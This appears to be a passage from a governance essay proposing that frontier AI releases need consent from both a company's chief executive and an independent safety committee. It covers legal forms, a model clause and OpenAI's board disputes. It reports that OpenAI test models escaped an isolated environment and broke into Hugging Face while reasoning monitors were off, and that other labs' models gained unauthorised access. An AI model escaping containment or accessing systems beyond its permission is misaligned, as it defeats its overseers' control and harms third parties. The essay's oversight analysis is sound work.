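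ISMP and Westbrook disagree less than it seems, since ISMP does not want nurses to double-check everything and Westbrook wants nurses to decide for themselves when a second check is worthwhile. Better evidence may come from Britain, where researchers in a five-year programme are developing a safe single check and plan to test it in a trial across groups of patients or wards (Halligan, 2025).

### Getting more from the second key

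Independent checks are rare in hospitals, partly because hospitals make them hard to do. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or weakened checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse, or a belief that the risk was low. An ethnographic study of children's wards, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, found that nurses used primed checks, in which the first nurse tells the second what to expect, to satisfy a two-signature rule. It called the process "performative at best". One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole check when the dose had been right for the last three shifts.

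A safety committee that has to approve every minor update will probably come to feel the same way. The break-even calculation suggests saving dual consent for releases that could do serious harm. The hospital evidence gives another reason to do so, which is that people check more carefully when they believe the check matters.

Dual consent risks biasing the committee, which normally knows that the chief executive wants the release. If the committee's staff write down their concerns before reading management's recommendation, they at least do not start from the chief executive's reasons.

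Individual feedback may also help. In two experiments described in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people watched an automated system for failures while doing other tasks. Those who shared the job with a partner and expected to be assessed only as a team individually found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, this drop in effort disappeared and pairs did better than individuals. A company could record each committee member's view of a release separately and later compare it with what happened.

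Some of the money might do more good if spent on better testing. If better tests cut the approval rate for bad releases from 30% to 20% with the chief executive deciding alone, the company would make 4 bad releases instead of 6. That is about the same as with a second consent at r = 0.5, but without the extra false refusals. Better tests do not help, though, if the chief executive sees the bad result and wants to release the model anyway.

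## Writing the rule: which acts need both consents, on what evidence, and in what legal form

Anyone drafting a dual consent rule must first list the decisions that could do serious harm. Launching a new model to the public obviously belongs on the list, but two of the best-documented disputes about safety review at OpenAI concerned a partner's trial and a claimed exemption from review.

### Two ways around a safety board

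In 2021, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before they reached users. According to Microsoft, a model that exceeded certain capability thresholds needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment".

Microsoft nevertheless tested a version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it. Madhyamam, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting where Altman had not mentioned it. In Altman's defence, Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leaders did not know about the test at the time. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in India, then confirmed it after the investigation appeared.

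Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, discussed the India test at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to AIChief, she thought the model posed no significant risk but wanted the company "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI handled safety better than Musk's company xAI. Even if so, the comparison doesn't explain why the review came too late. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the test among the red flags that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in 2023.

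A rule that covered only OpenAI's own launches would not have applied to this test, because Microsoft ran it. A developer should therefore require both consents before it gives a partner a model, and its contract should bar the partner from offering the model to users without both consents.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described another way of bypassing the board. She said in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's. According to AI Directory, she sent the model to the board anyway.

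Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a paid expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said it needed none. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reports. If Murati meant this model, her account contradicts the assumption that it was released without a safety review, and her account deserves more weight because she was there.

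Murati now runs a competing company, but she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman testified the following week and rejected Musk's central claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk plans to appeal (KTVU's *Live updates* (2026)). The verdict was about Musk's legal claims, so it doesn't establish whether Altman misled Murati.

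A spoken claim that the lawyers had approved an exemption nearly kept a model from being reviewed, and the review went ahead because one executive checked the claim. Under a better rule, an exemption would take effect only after its author had put it in writing and the safety committee's staff had received it.

### Which acts to cover

A rule that covers only "new models" is too narrow. ChatGPT put a simple chat interface on a close relative of models that developers could already use. The change in who could use the technology, and how easily, mattered more than the change in the model. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without any communication with it. Zilis is hardly neutral, since she works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with him.

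| Act | Suggested treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public release of a new model | Both consents above a set capability threshold | Below it, the reviews would probably cost more than they saved |
| Publishing a model's weights | Both consents, given separately from any consent to offer the model as a service | The company cannot recall the copies |
| Wider access | Both consents when a new group of users could misuse a dangerous capability | Safeguards that suit vetted customers may not suit the public |
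| Weakened safeguards | Both consents | A model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights |
| Major updates | Both consents when the model gains significant new capabilities or tools | A series of updates can amount to a new model |
| Internal use and hazardous testing | Both consents to a general plan | A model can do harm before its release |

The last row is the most contentious, because it goes beyond release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A rule covering only public release would not have applied to any of the decisions that led to the incident. Not For Private Gain lists several of these decisions, including how to test an unreleased model of unknown capability, whether to supervise it, and how soon to resume after a partial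 fix. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping them "was not required". The tests resumed on July 7, after a server crash and a patch. OpenAI was not running its monitors of the models' reasoning on these tests.

OpenAI isn't the only company with this problem. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

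If the rule covers internal use, a part-time committee cannot approve each of thousands of tests, but it could approve a testing plan that sets out how staff will isolate the models, which monitors must run, and who can stop a test. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists some useful triggers for a fresh check, including giving a model to new teams, giving it new tools, and using it to run significant internal operations.

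Such a plan might not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the committee could have underestimated the models just as the engineers did. But if the plan had required working monitors, running the tests without them would have been a clear breach that any engineer could report.

### Who decides whether the rule applies

If management alone classifies each change, it can avoid the committee by calling a launch a pilot, a preview or a minor update. But a committee that had to classify every change would spend its time on trivia. As a reasonable compromise, management could log every planned change with a proposed classification, and the committee's staff could read the log. The committee's chair could declare any entry covered by the rule, and management could not reverse the decision.

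The rule should measure each update against the version both key holders last approved. Suppose the approved version succeeds at a dangerous task 20% of the time, five updates each add four percentage points, and a change of more than ten points triggers the rule. The third update would trigger it, because the success rate would then be 12 points above the approved version's. If each update were compared only with the one before, none would trigger the rule, even though the success rate would reach 40%.

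METR's template also sets lighter requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model, a category taken from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company could use this category to reduce its committee's work, provided the committee's own staff agree that the model belongs in it.

### What should be in the evidence file

The committee members need a file that lets them judge the release, early enough to use it. The EU's code offers a starting point. Under the code, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, evaluators should have adequate access to the model, which may include a version with minimal safeguards, and to documents such as earlier test results. The code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. Independent outside evaluators should also generally test a new model.

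For a dual consent rule, the file should contain:

- the exact version of the model and the safeguards proposed for it
- the raw results of every required test, including failed and abandoned ones
- what has changed since the last approved version
- incidents during testing, and what staff did about them
- the outside evaluators' report and any disagreement among the company's own staff
- how the company would restrict or withdraw the model if something went wrong

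The evidence given to the committee should have a section for each kind of risk the company has promised to assess, and the review period should not start while any section is blank. Otherwise management can leave out an awkward subject, and the committee members may not notice.

Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees are "fully protected". This is sensible for most business, but it means committee members could approve a dangerous release based on a misleading summary without breaching their duty. The rule itself therefore has to require them to check some of the evidence.

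Members should also be able to question evaluators without a manager in the room. McCauley testified that OpenAI's earlier board "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told directors that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. A signed register of approvals, open to every director, would have let them check his claim quickly.

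Evaluators may not speak freely if they think they could be fired for it. In October 2026, OpenAI defended its dismissal of safety researchers over an alleged "breach of trust", while the researchers claimed that the dismissals would make others afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). Whoever is right, a company could reassure its evaluators with a rule that it must notify the committee before dismissing anyone who has given the committee evidence.

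The committee also needs staff to analyse what it receives, because a right to see raw data is of little use to four part-time directors on their own. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had dedicated staff to help the Safety and Security Committee oversee the company. A drafter should therefore write a minimum number of staff and a budget into the rule.

### Separate judgements, conditions and expiry

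As with independent checks in hospitals, the chief executive and each committee member should write down a provisional decision, with reasons, before they confer. The company secretary can collect these and open them all at the same time. Anyone may change their mind afterwards, but both the provisional and final decisions stay on record.

Lawyers will probably object that a written doubt could become evidence against the company if the release goes wrong. The risk is real, and some members may respond by writing as little as possible. But without a record, the company cannot find out whether a member keeps spotting problems that the others miss.

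Committee members will often want to approve a release only if the company first fixes something. A useful condition has a test that shows whether the company has met it, and the committee's staff should confirm the result. "Block at least 95% of the attacks in the agreed test set" is much better than "Improve the cyber safeguards", which is too vague. Engineers may tune the safeguards to the test set, so the committee's staff should withhold some attacks from them.

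A consent should lapse if the model, its safeguards or the evidence changes materially, and in any case after a fixed period. Sixty days is a convenient limit because it matches section 141(f). Under that section, a director can sign a written consent that takes effect on a future event, but it must take effect within 60 days, and the director can revoke it before then.

METR's template has the developer reassess its most capable models at least every six months after launch, with some exceptions. If the committee misses a review date, the company could freeze any expansion of access until the review is done. Shutting down the service over a missed review would be excessive, because people depend on it.

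### Two consents to release, one to halt

A company could let either the chief executive or the safety committee halt a release or a test, but require both to consent before it starts or resumes. The main reason is that stopping is usually easier to undo than continuing. If a halt is a mistake, the company can restart the model a week later, but it may not be able to repair the damage from a model that should have been stopped.

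The person who sees the danger may be in a minority at first. During the Hugging Face incident, staff had several chances to stop the tests and didn't take them. Requiring only one key holder's consent to stop would have made a halt more likely, but only if someone had told that key holder what was happening. For fast-moving tests, the engineer on duty should be able to stop the run without waiting for either key holder.

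There are good arguments against a one-person halt. It produces more false alarms. If each key holder would wrongly halt a model in 2% of months, independently of the other, at least one would do so in nearly 4%. Halting a model already in use can also hurt innocent customers, including security teams that use it to defend their systems. A committee could also threaten a halt to get its way on something unrelated.

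The power to halt can also make people careless about consenting. A doubtful member may vote yes, assuming the committee can always stop the model later. The committee can't do that once the weights are published, and with other releases the harm may come before anyone notices.

On balance, either key holder should be able to halt a model alone, because these problems are easier to limit than the harm from a model that nobody can stop in time. Whoever halts it should have to give a written safety reason within a day. The company should normally start by blocking new users or the dangerous function, and withdraw the model fully only in serious cases. Both key holders should have to consent before the company lifts the halt. Otherwise, the chief executive could cancel the committee's halt an hour later.

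### Where to put the rule

The same rule can bind a company tightly or hardly at all, depending on which document contains it. OpenAI's public benefit corporation and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts a company under the direction of its board, unless the law or the company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state, provides otherwise.

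| Form | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The board, normally by majority | The board, by disciplining or dismissing officers |
| Committee charter | Usually the board | The board; the committee has little recourse if the board disagrees |
| Certificate of incorporation | The board and the stockholders together | The company and its stockholders, in court |
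| Contract with a stockholder | The company and that stockholder | That stockholder, in court |
| Undertaking to a regulator | The company, with the regulator's agreement | The regulator |
| Published framework under SB 53 | The company, if it publishes the change and its reasons | California's attorney general |

A board resolution is the quickest way to start, but the board can repeal it at its next meeting. A committee charter can set out the members' powers, staff and procedure in more detail, but it has much the same weakness.

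A charter also has to account for Delaware's default rule that only directors can be voting members of a board committee that exercises the board's powers. An outside scientist can advise the committee, but the company would need a different legal basis to give that scientist a vote.

A quorum is normally a majority of the members then serving, and a majority of those present can decide. With four members, three make a quorum and two of those three can approve a release. If two of the four resign, the remaining two can still act. The charter should therefore require votes from a majority of all seats, including vacant ones. When a committee acts without a meeting, every member must consent in writing, so one opponent could block a release that the other three supported. The committee can avoid this by voting at a meeting, which can be a video call.

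The certificate of incorporation is much harder to change. It can also transfer some of the board's powers to other people, so a company could use it to create a safety committee with members who are not directors. The board and then the stockholders must normally approve an amendment, and the certificate can set a higher threshold for changes to the safety rule. But if the founders control both the board and most of the votes, they can still remove the rule unless someone else must also approve the change.

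A court may be able to stop a forbidden release, but a judgment would do little good after the company has published the model's weights. Section 124, in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers*, lets a stockholder sue to prevent a company from acting beyond its powers. Under the same section, such an act is not invalid merely because the company lacked the power to do it.

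### Consent by contract, and the Moelis case

A company can also promise a stockholder that it will not release a model without the committee's consent. Until recently, it was doubtful whether such promises were lawful in Delaware. In February 2024, the state's Court of Chancery ruled on an agreement that required the board of the investment bank Moelis & Company to get the founder's approval before taking various actions. The court held 18 of these requirements void because they took decisions away from the board.

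The legislature responded that summer by adding section 122(18). It lets a company promise by contract to a current or prospective stockholder that it will get the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies" before taking specified actions. A safety committee could be one of those bodies. The contract cannot override the certificate of incorporation, and a court can apply the usual remedies if the company breaks the contract.

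The new section did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the Moelis case continued under the old law. On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Chancery Court's decision because the challenge had come too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026), a later Chancery opinion, explains that the Supreme Court considered the agreement at most voidable, meaning that it took effect unless someone successfully challenged it, because Moelis could lawfully have put the same powers in its certificate. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the requirements violated section 141(a).

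That question still matters for older agreements in litigation. For a new contract with a stockholder, section 122(18) settles most of it. The section does not protect a contract with someone who owns no stock, such as an independent scientist. One solution is for a nonprofit stockholder to sign a contract that requires the company to get the committee's consent. OpenAI's structure would suit this because the Foundation owns a special class of the corporation's stock. The SSC's approval right may already rest on an unpublished contract of this kind.

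The choice of stockholder matters because the two parties can also agree to cancel the contract. A chief executive who is also a major stockholder would be a poor choice, because they would be enforcing a limit on themselves.

Drafters should watch for a "fiduciary out" like the one added by a settlement in the Goosehead case. The insurance company's founders had the right to approve major decisions. The clause lets the board go ahead without their approval if it reasonably decides that its legal duties require it, normally after hearing their objections. In a dual consent contract, the same clause would let the board release a model that the committee had refused. Section 122(18) does not require such a clause. If the company's lawyers insist on one, they could limit it to halting a model, so that the board could not use it to force a release.

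### What an undertaking adds

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can press OpenAI to keep its promises about the SSC even if its whole board is unwilling. Their agreements with the company also require regular meetings, and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, such as a change of control.

Most developers will never face similar pressure to make such promises, because few have a charity to restructure. Enforcement also depends on the officials' priorities and on what the company tells them. Outside groups can urge the officials to act, as Not For Private Gain has done, but usually cannot enforce the promises.

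### How SB 53 can make a published rule enforceable

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, offers a simpler route. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, and Kodama and Chen explain that they can be fined up to $1 million per violation if they break it. A company can therefore make dual consent a legal duty by including it in its framework.

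A dispute about OpenAI shows how much the wording matters. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI committed to giving each new model a risk tier for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no tiers in the published reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It published evaluations under that framework, but the Midas Project points out that they do not assess loss of control.

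OpenAI could have assigned the tiers without publishing them, and outsiders would have no way to tell. A dual consent rule should therefore require the company to publish, on the day of each release, the dates on which the chief executive and the safety committee consented, so that outsiders would notice if a statement were missing.

Even for the smallest company that the law's strict rules cover, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". This gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, provides for work with outside evaluators, while the framework it published to comply with SB 53 says only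 that the company "may solicit and obtain input".

The protection for employees may matter more than the fine. California-based staff who reasonably believe that their company has broken its framework can report it to the authorities, and the company cannot legally retaliate. An engineer who saw a launch go ahead without the committee's consent could therefore give the authorities the evidence.

The strongest arrangement would put the requirement of two consents in the certificate, the procedure in the committee's charter, and both in the published framework. The company could then update its tests every few months without reconsidering who must consent. If the stockholders will not change the certificate, the next best choice is a contract with a nonprofit stockholder.

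### A model clause

The figures in square brackets are starting points that each company should adjust.

1. The company may not carry out a covered act without the express written consent of both the chief executive and the Safety Committee. Silence, absence and the passing of a deadline are not consent.
2. For a model above the capability threshold, the covered acts are: making it available outside the company, including to a partner; publishing its weights; opening it to a new class of users; weakening a safeguard; and giving it capabilities or tools materially beyond those of the version last approved. Testing or using such a model internally is also a covered act, unless it follows a plan that both key holders have approved.
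3. Management must log every planned change to a model, its safeguards or its users. The committee's chair may declare any change a covered act. An exemption has no effect until the committee's staff receive it in writing.
4. Evaluators must have at least [20] business days with the model. The committee must then have the complete evidence file for at least [10] business days. Its members and staff may test the model and question any evaluator in private.
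5. The chief executive and each committee member must record a provisional decision and reasons before they confer. The committee consents only by the votes of a majority of all its seats, at a meeting.
6. A consent covers only the version and safeguards it names, with any changes that its conditions require. It takes effect when the committee's staff confirm that the company has met those conditions. It lapses after [60] days if the company has not used it, or earlier if material new evidence appears.
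7. Either key holder may halt a covered act at any time by giving a safety reason in writing within [24] hours. The committee's chair may do this on its behalf. The act may resume only with both consents.
8. The company must publish the dates of both consents on the day of release. Both key holders must review the model every [six] months while it remains available. If they miss a review, the company may not expand access until they complete it.
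9. The company may not amend or suspend this clause without the committee's consent.

The ninth paragraph has full effect only if the company puts it in a document that the board cannot change alone. If it were in an ordinary board resolution, the board could repeal it along with the rest.

### One release from start to finish

Suppose a company with a four-member committee wants to give its current model a tool for running code on customers' computers. It hopes to launch in late May 2027.

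- **April 5.** Management logs the change as a minor update. The committee's staff compare it with the last approved version and see that the tool is new, so the chair declares the launch a covered act. Internal and outside evaluators get access the same day.
- **April 30.** The evaluators finish their 20 business days.
- **May 3.** Management submits the evidence file with nothing under "loss of control". The company secretary returns it, and the review period does not start.
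- **May 6.** Management submits the complete file.
- **May 12.** Two evaluators meet the committee in private. One explains that the safeguards block a harmful request made all at once but often miss it when a user spreads it over several conversations. The summary had mentioned this only in an appendix.
- **May 20.** After ten business days with the file, the chief executive and the members hand in their provisional decisions. The chief executive would release the model as it is. One member would refuse, and three would consent if the company fixed the weakness. After a discussion, the committee votes three to one for consent with that condition, and the chief executive agrees to it.
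- **May 28.** Engineers have changed the safeguards. The committee's staff repeat the test with examples that the engineers have not seen, and confirm that the model now meets the agreed standard. Both consents take effect.
- **June 1.** The company releases the model and publishes the dates of the two consents. If it had waited beyond July 19, the consents would have lapsed.
- **June 9.** A customer reports that the tool has deleted files outside the folder it was meant to use. The chair halts access to the tool for all customers and gives written reasons that evening. The rest of the model stays available.
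- **June 16.** Engineers have fixed the fault and the committee's staff have tested the repair. Both key holders consent, and the company turns the tool back on.
- **December 1.** The key holders begin their six-month review, with the June incident in the file.

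## When one key holder is captured

A chief executive who controls the safety committee doesn't need to break a dual consent rule, because the members will consent anyway. In the earlier example of 100 proposed releases, the company would make 6 bad releases with a fully captured committee, compared with 1.8 with an independent one. In practice, a captured committee could be worse than none, because customers and officials may trust a release more if they believe a second body has examined it.

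### How a chief executive can come to control the committee

The most direct way for a chief executive to capture the committee is to choose its members. If all of them serve one-year terms, the whole committee can change within a year. With five seats and five-year terms, one ending each year, a chief executive who influenced every appointment would need three years to get a majority. Removing members is faster, and as with the president's power to dismiss a certifier, the threat of removal may be enough.

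A chief executive can also capture the committee by controlling what its members know. Management usually decides which tests to run, who presents the results and when the committee receives the papers, and members rarely know which results they haven't seen. Managers can mislead the committee without acting in bad faith, because those who have spent months on a model get used to its problems and will understate them.

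Staff and money matter for similar reasons. Analysts on loan from the company know they will go back to a manager who wanted the launch. A committee with no budget has to ask the chief executive to pay for every extra test, and it will probably ask for fewer.

Pay and business ties give a member something to lose. A director might depend on a large fee or run a firm that buys from the developer on terms the chief executive can change.

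Social pressure is the hardest form of capture to write a rule against. Committee members see the chief executive often, usually like them, and may rely on the same circle of people for their next job. A member who refuses a release also has to face the employees who spent a year building the model.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do it, since the nonprofit controlled the company and investors had no votes on its board. But Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had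 voted for the dismissal.

Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Fortune (2024) reported that three directors who had focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats. Altman regained his board seat the following March, according to Silicon UK. In May, weeks after OpenAI broke up its main team for long-term AI safety, Fortune (2024) reported that he would lead the new Safety and Security Committee (SSC). He was one of four directors OpenAI named to lead it, and of the other three, only Adam D'Angelo had served on the board that dismissed him. Within about six months of his dismissal, the chief executive was helping to run the committee that advised the board on his own safety decisions. He left the committee in September.

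The directors used the strongest power a board has, dismissing the chief executive, but they could not make the dismissal last because staff and investors could take away most of what the board controlled. Many employees also expected to sell shares in a deal that the dismissal had put at risk. A board's legal authority over a chief executive is therefore less effective when the people who do the work would rather follow the chief executive.

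One case doesn't prove that a popular chief executive always wins. The directors explained very little in public and seem to have had no plan for the staff's reaction, so a better prepared board might have held out. The dispute was also about the chief executive's job. Employees have much less to accept when a safety committee refuses a single release, because they keep their leader and can go back to work on the model's faults. This is a good argument for dual consent, since a board whose only real power is to dismiss the chief executive has to risk the whole company to stop one model.

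The memory of 2023 could still weaken a committee. Its members know that three of the directors who challenged Altman are gone, and even without being threatened, they may consent to a doubtful release to avoid another fight.

### Who sits on OpenAI's safety committee now

In its September 2026 report, Not For Private Gain counted ten directors of the OpenAI Foundation. All except Kolter also sat on the board of the public benefit corporation. OpenAI had promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a second director would sit only on the Foundation's board by late October, but had not yet named one.

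On September 9, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). He may observe meetings of the corporation's board but can't vote. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems act as people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced models.

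Paul Christiano seems hard to capture. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The Foundation cited this kind of independence as a reason for choosing him, saying its governance is stronger "with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

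*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year after OpenAI's restructuring, agrees that the appointment kept the promise, about six weeks early. But it calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards, and suggests that OpenAI wanted good publicity after the Hugging Face incident. That may be true, but the appointee's effect on releases will depend much more on what he can see and how the committee votes.

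The votes may not have changed much. The SSC had four members in 2025. If the same four still serve, Christiano makes five, and the three who also sit on the corporation's board can outvote him and Kolter. As with the keys at Ronin, the number of seats matters less than who controls them. A company that wanted the two independent members to have more influence could require at least one of them to vote for any consent, but the two could then block a release that the other three supported.

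The overlap has a reasonable defence. Directors who follow the business hear about new products early, and on safety and security issues the corporation's board may consider only OpenAI's mission. The agreements with the attorneys general also require directors who sit on both boards to take annual training from the corporation's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. But the same people discuss revenue and the planned stock listing with Altman at one meeting and are supposed to put that aside at another. Training can teach them that duty, but it can't do much about the habit of seeing a delay as a business problem. Altman is also a Foundation director, so unless he stands aside, he votes on who joins the board from which the SSC draws its members.

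Six of the ten directors also have business ties, according to Not For Private Gain. D'Angelo, for example, runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. The two directors who joined in July run Nubank and the bank BNY, which are also customers. The corporation's board decides for itself whether such a tie compromises a director's independence.

A tie like this creates a way to influence a committee member, but it does not prove that anyone has used it. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman even though he was already selling access to OpenAI's models through Poe. A customer may even want a supplier to be more careful. Still, a committee member whose company needs good prices or early access from OpenAI has a reason to stay on friendly terms with its management, and outsiders cannot tell whether that affects a vote.

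### Who works for the committee

Kolter and his colleagues are part-time directors, so their independence depends a good deal on who prepares their work. Under the agreements, the corporation must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. The contract that sets out this support is not public. If the SSC relies on this support, it depends on the company it is meant to check for staff and resources.

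The Foundation hired its first full-time employees in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive of its own in September. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that the corporation "does AI research and ensures safety". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the Foundation as an overseer. That may read too much into one answer, since the question was whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, but it fits the Foundation's hiring, which has all been for grants and general operations.

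The Foundation can afford to hire specialists. It said in March that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, and ten specialists at $1 million each would cost 1% of that. *OpenAI Report Card*, written after Christiano joined, repeats the doubts about the SSC's resources, so his appointment did not settle them.

OpenAI has also changed how its safety staff report to management. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026, and the company moved safety work into its research organisation, according to The Next Web. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, later cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work by subject among existing teams. Constantin worried that no single team now had a full view of the risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders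 for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

According to OpenAI, one person, Jain, has the whole picture, and she works for management. The SSC therefore knows whom to ask, but if Jain misjudges a problem or is pressured to play it down, the members may never hear of it. They need to be able to talk to the subject leaders separately.

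A committee can be badly informed without being captured. OpenAI did not realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face until a week later, after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so management could not have told the SSC about the attack before then. OpenAI has not said whether the SSC knew about the earlier failures to contain the models. If managers knew about those failures and did not tell the committee, that would be much more worrying than the week's delay.

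### The letter from three dismissed employees

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with outside organisations.

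The two sides disagree about nearly everything that led to the dismissals. OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) adds that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics.

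Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported her mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message. Balesni worked on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. All three denied leaking to the press.

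Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company has to protect its secrets, and people who have just lost their jobs are not neutral witnesses. OpenAI also dismissed two safety researchers in 2024 over alleged leaks, after what The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* called an internal power struggle. Two similar episodes could mean that the company has a problem with leaks, or that accusing critics of leaking is an easy way to remove them.

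The letter is more useful as evidence of whether staff can reach the committee. Sending it proves little, since anyone can write to a director and the three no longer had jobs to lose. But Balesni says he did his work in discussion with board members and senior executives, so at least one researcher could talk to directors while still employed. Wang's former colleagues may now be less sure that they can. The letter says that the policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", while OpenAI calls its policies clear. Employees who don't know which account is true will probably share less with anyone outside their own team, including directors.

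The SSC had a particular reason to look into the dismissals. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, which OpenAI had said in July the committee would oversee. A committee should want to know why management has removed two of the people who investigated a serious failure, even if the reason is a good one. It could read the file in private and publish one sentence on whether it was satisfied.

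The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to shut out external auditors, but that has not happened. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, began assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company on November 16. Their rules cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. This is probably the most important improvement since the critics' September report, because it could give the SSC a source of information outside management. It would help most if the assessors could report directly to the committee, and if management could not end their access without the committee's agreement.

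### When investors, a government or a faction capture a key holder

Investors can capture a chief executive without speaking to the committee. Suppose a lender will release the second half of a $20 billion loan only if a new model is on sale by June. A chief executive who needs the money to pay for computing will find it very hard to judge that model fairly in May. OpenAI expects to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, which would add pressure from the stock market. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power over directors and the SSC's contractual rights will survive the listing.

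If investors capture the chief executive, they do less damage than if they capture the committee, because the committee provides most of the restraint and can still block a release. The danger is greater if the investors can also choose or remove the directors who sit on the committee.

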